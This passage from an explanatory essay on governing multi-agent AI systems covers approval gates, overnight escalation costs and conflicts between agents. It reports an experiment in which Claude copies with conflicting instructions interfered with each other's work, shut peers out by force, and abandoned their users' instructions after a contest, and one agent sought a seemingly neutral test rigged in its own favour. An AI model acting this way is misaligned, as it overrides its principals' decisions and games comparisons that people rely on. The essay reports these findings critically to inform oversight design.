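Escalation requires someone who is available to respond. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes approval gates, which block an agent's irreversible actions until a human confirms them. The agent can notify the human by email or chat and resume once the approval arrives. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) recommends that such systems fail closed, meaning that an action goes ahead only if every required check has explicitly cleared it. This is safer than treating silence as consent, but work stops when nobody is available to approve it.

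Suppose the reviewer escalates the merge at 18:00 and the user returns at 09:00. If the team loses half a minute of useful work for each minute of delay, the 15-hour wait adds 450 minutes, raising e from 10 to 460. The most the team can lose by not waiting is 200, so no value of p justifies waiting for the user. If the reviewer sends two questions an hour overnight, the user will also find 30 questions in the morning, which would take five hours to answer at ten minutes each.

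The reviewer shouldn't act alone, even when waiting for approval would cause serious problems. It can refuse for now and suggest a way to continue that doesn't need the approval. Tallam's design includes responses besides allowing or denying an action, such as narrowing what the agent may do, modifying the action, or deferring it until a condition is met. The reviewer could approve the documentation in a change, hold back the settings file, and let the coder continue on a separate branch.

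The operator can prevent most overnight stalls by naming a substitute decision-maker. The user might authorise the lead agent to decide on ordinary merges between 18:00 and 09:00 but keep deletions and payments for the morning. Each escalation should state the decision needed, the reviewer's recommendation, the deadline for an answer and what will happen if none arrives. If the action is risky, the default should be to change nothing.

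### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents sometimes need a human because their instructions conflict, even though each request is proper. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had instructions to translate the same Python program, each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

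All the models soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began to interfere with one another's work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| No settlement | The conflict was still going on at the end |

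With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, undid the damage and asked a human to intervene.

The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action sooner. A LessWrong post about the research leaves open whether the cooperation emerged by itself or Anthropic trained the model for it. All three agents were copies of one model, and agents from different companies might find it harder to agree.

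Agents can end a conflict without carrying out their principals' instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions and let the winner take over. One agent had also looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Even a fair contest would only have shown which version was fastest, and a user might have chosen a language because their staff know it or because other programs depend on it.

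### What peers may settle themselves

Peers can settle a conflict themselves if the result still carries out every principal's instructions. Two coders that both need to edit the login file can agree who goes first, and if two have chosen the same branch name, one can rename its branch. If the coders have an even chance of choosing the wrong order and a mistake wastes 5 minutes, a correct answer from the user saves about 2.5 minutes on average, which doesn't justify a 10-minute review.

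The choice of programming language, by contrast, is worth escalating. If three principals want different languages and an agent has no information about which should prevail, it will be wrong two thirds of the time if it picks one at random. With a loss of 200 minutes and q = 0.01, a ten-minute review avoids about 131 minutes of expected loss. The agents also lack the authority to choose, so an agent that concedes gives up a decision that belongs to its principal.

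If the same user gave all the conflicting instructions, asking them one short question should be enough. If the agents serve different people, each agent should tell its own principal about the conflict, and the principals or someone with authority over the shared program should decide. The agents can help by agreeing to stop changing the program, keeping a working copy of each version and testing them all the same way. They can then send everyone the same summary of the options and test results, and work on tasks the decision doesn't affect until they get an answer.
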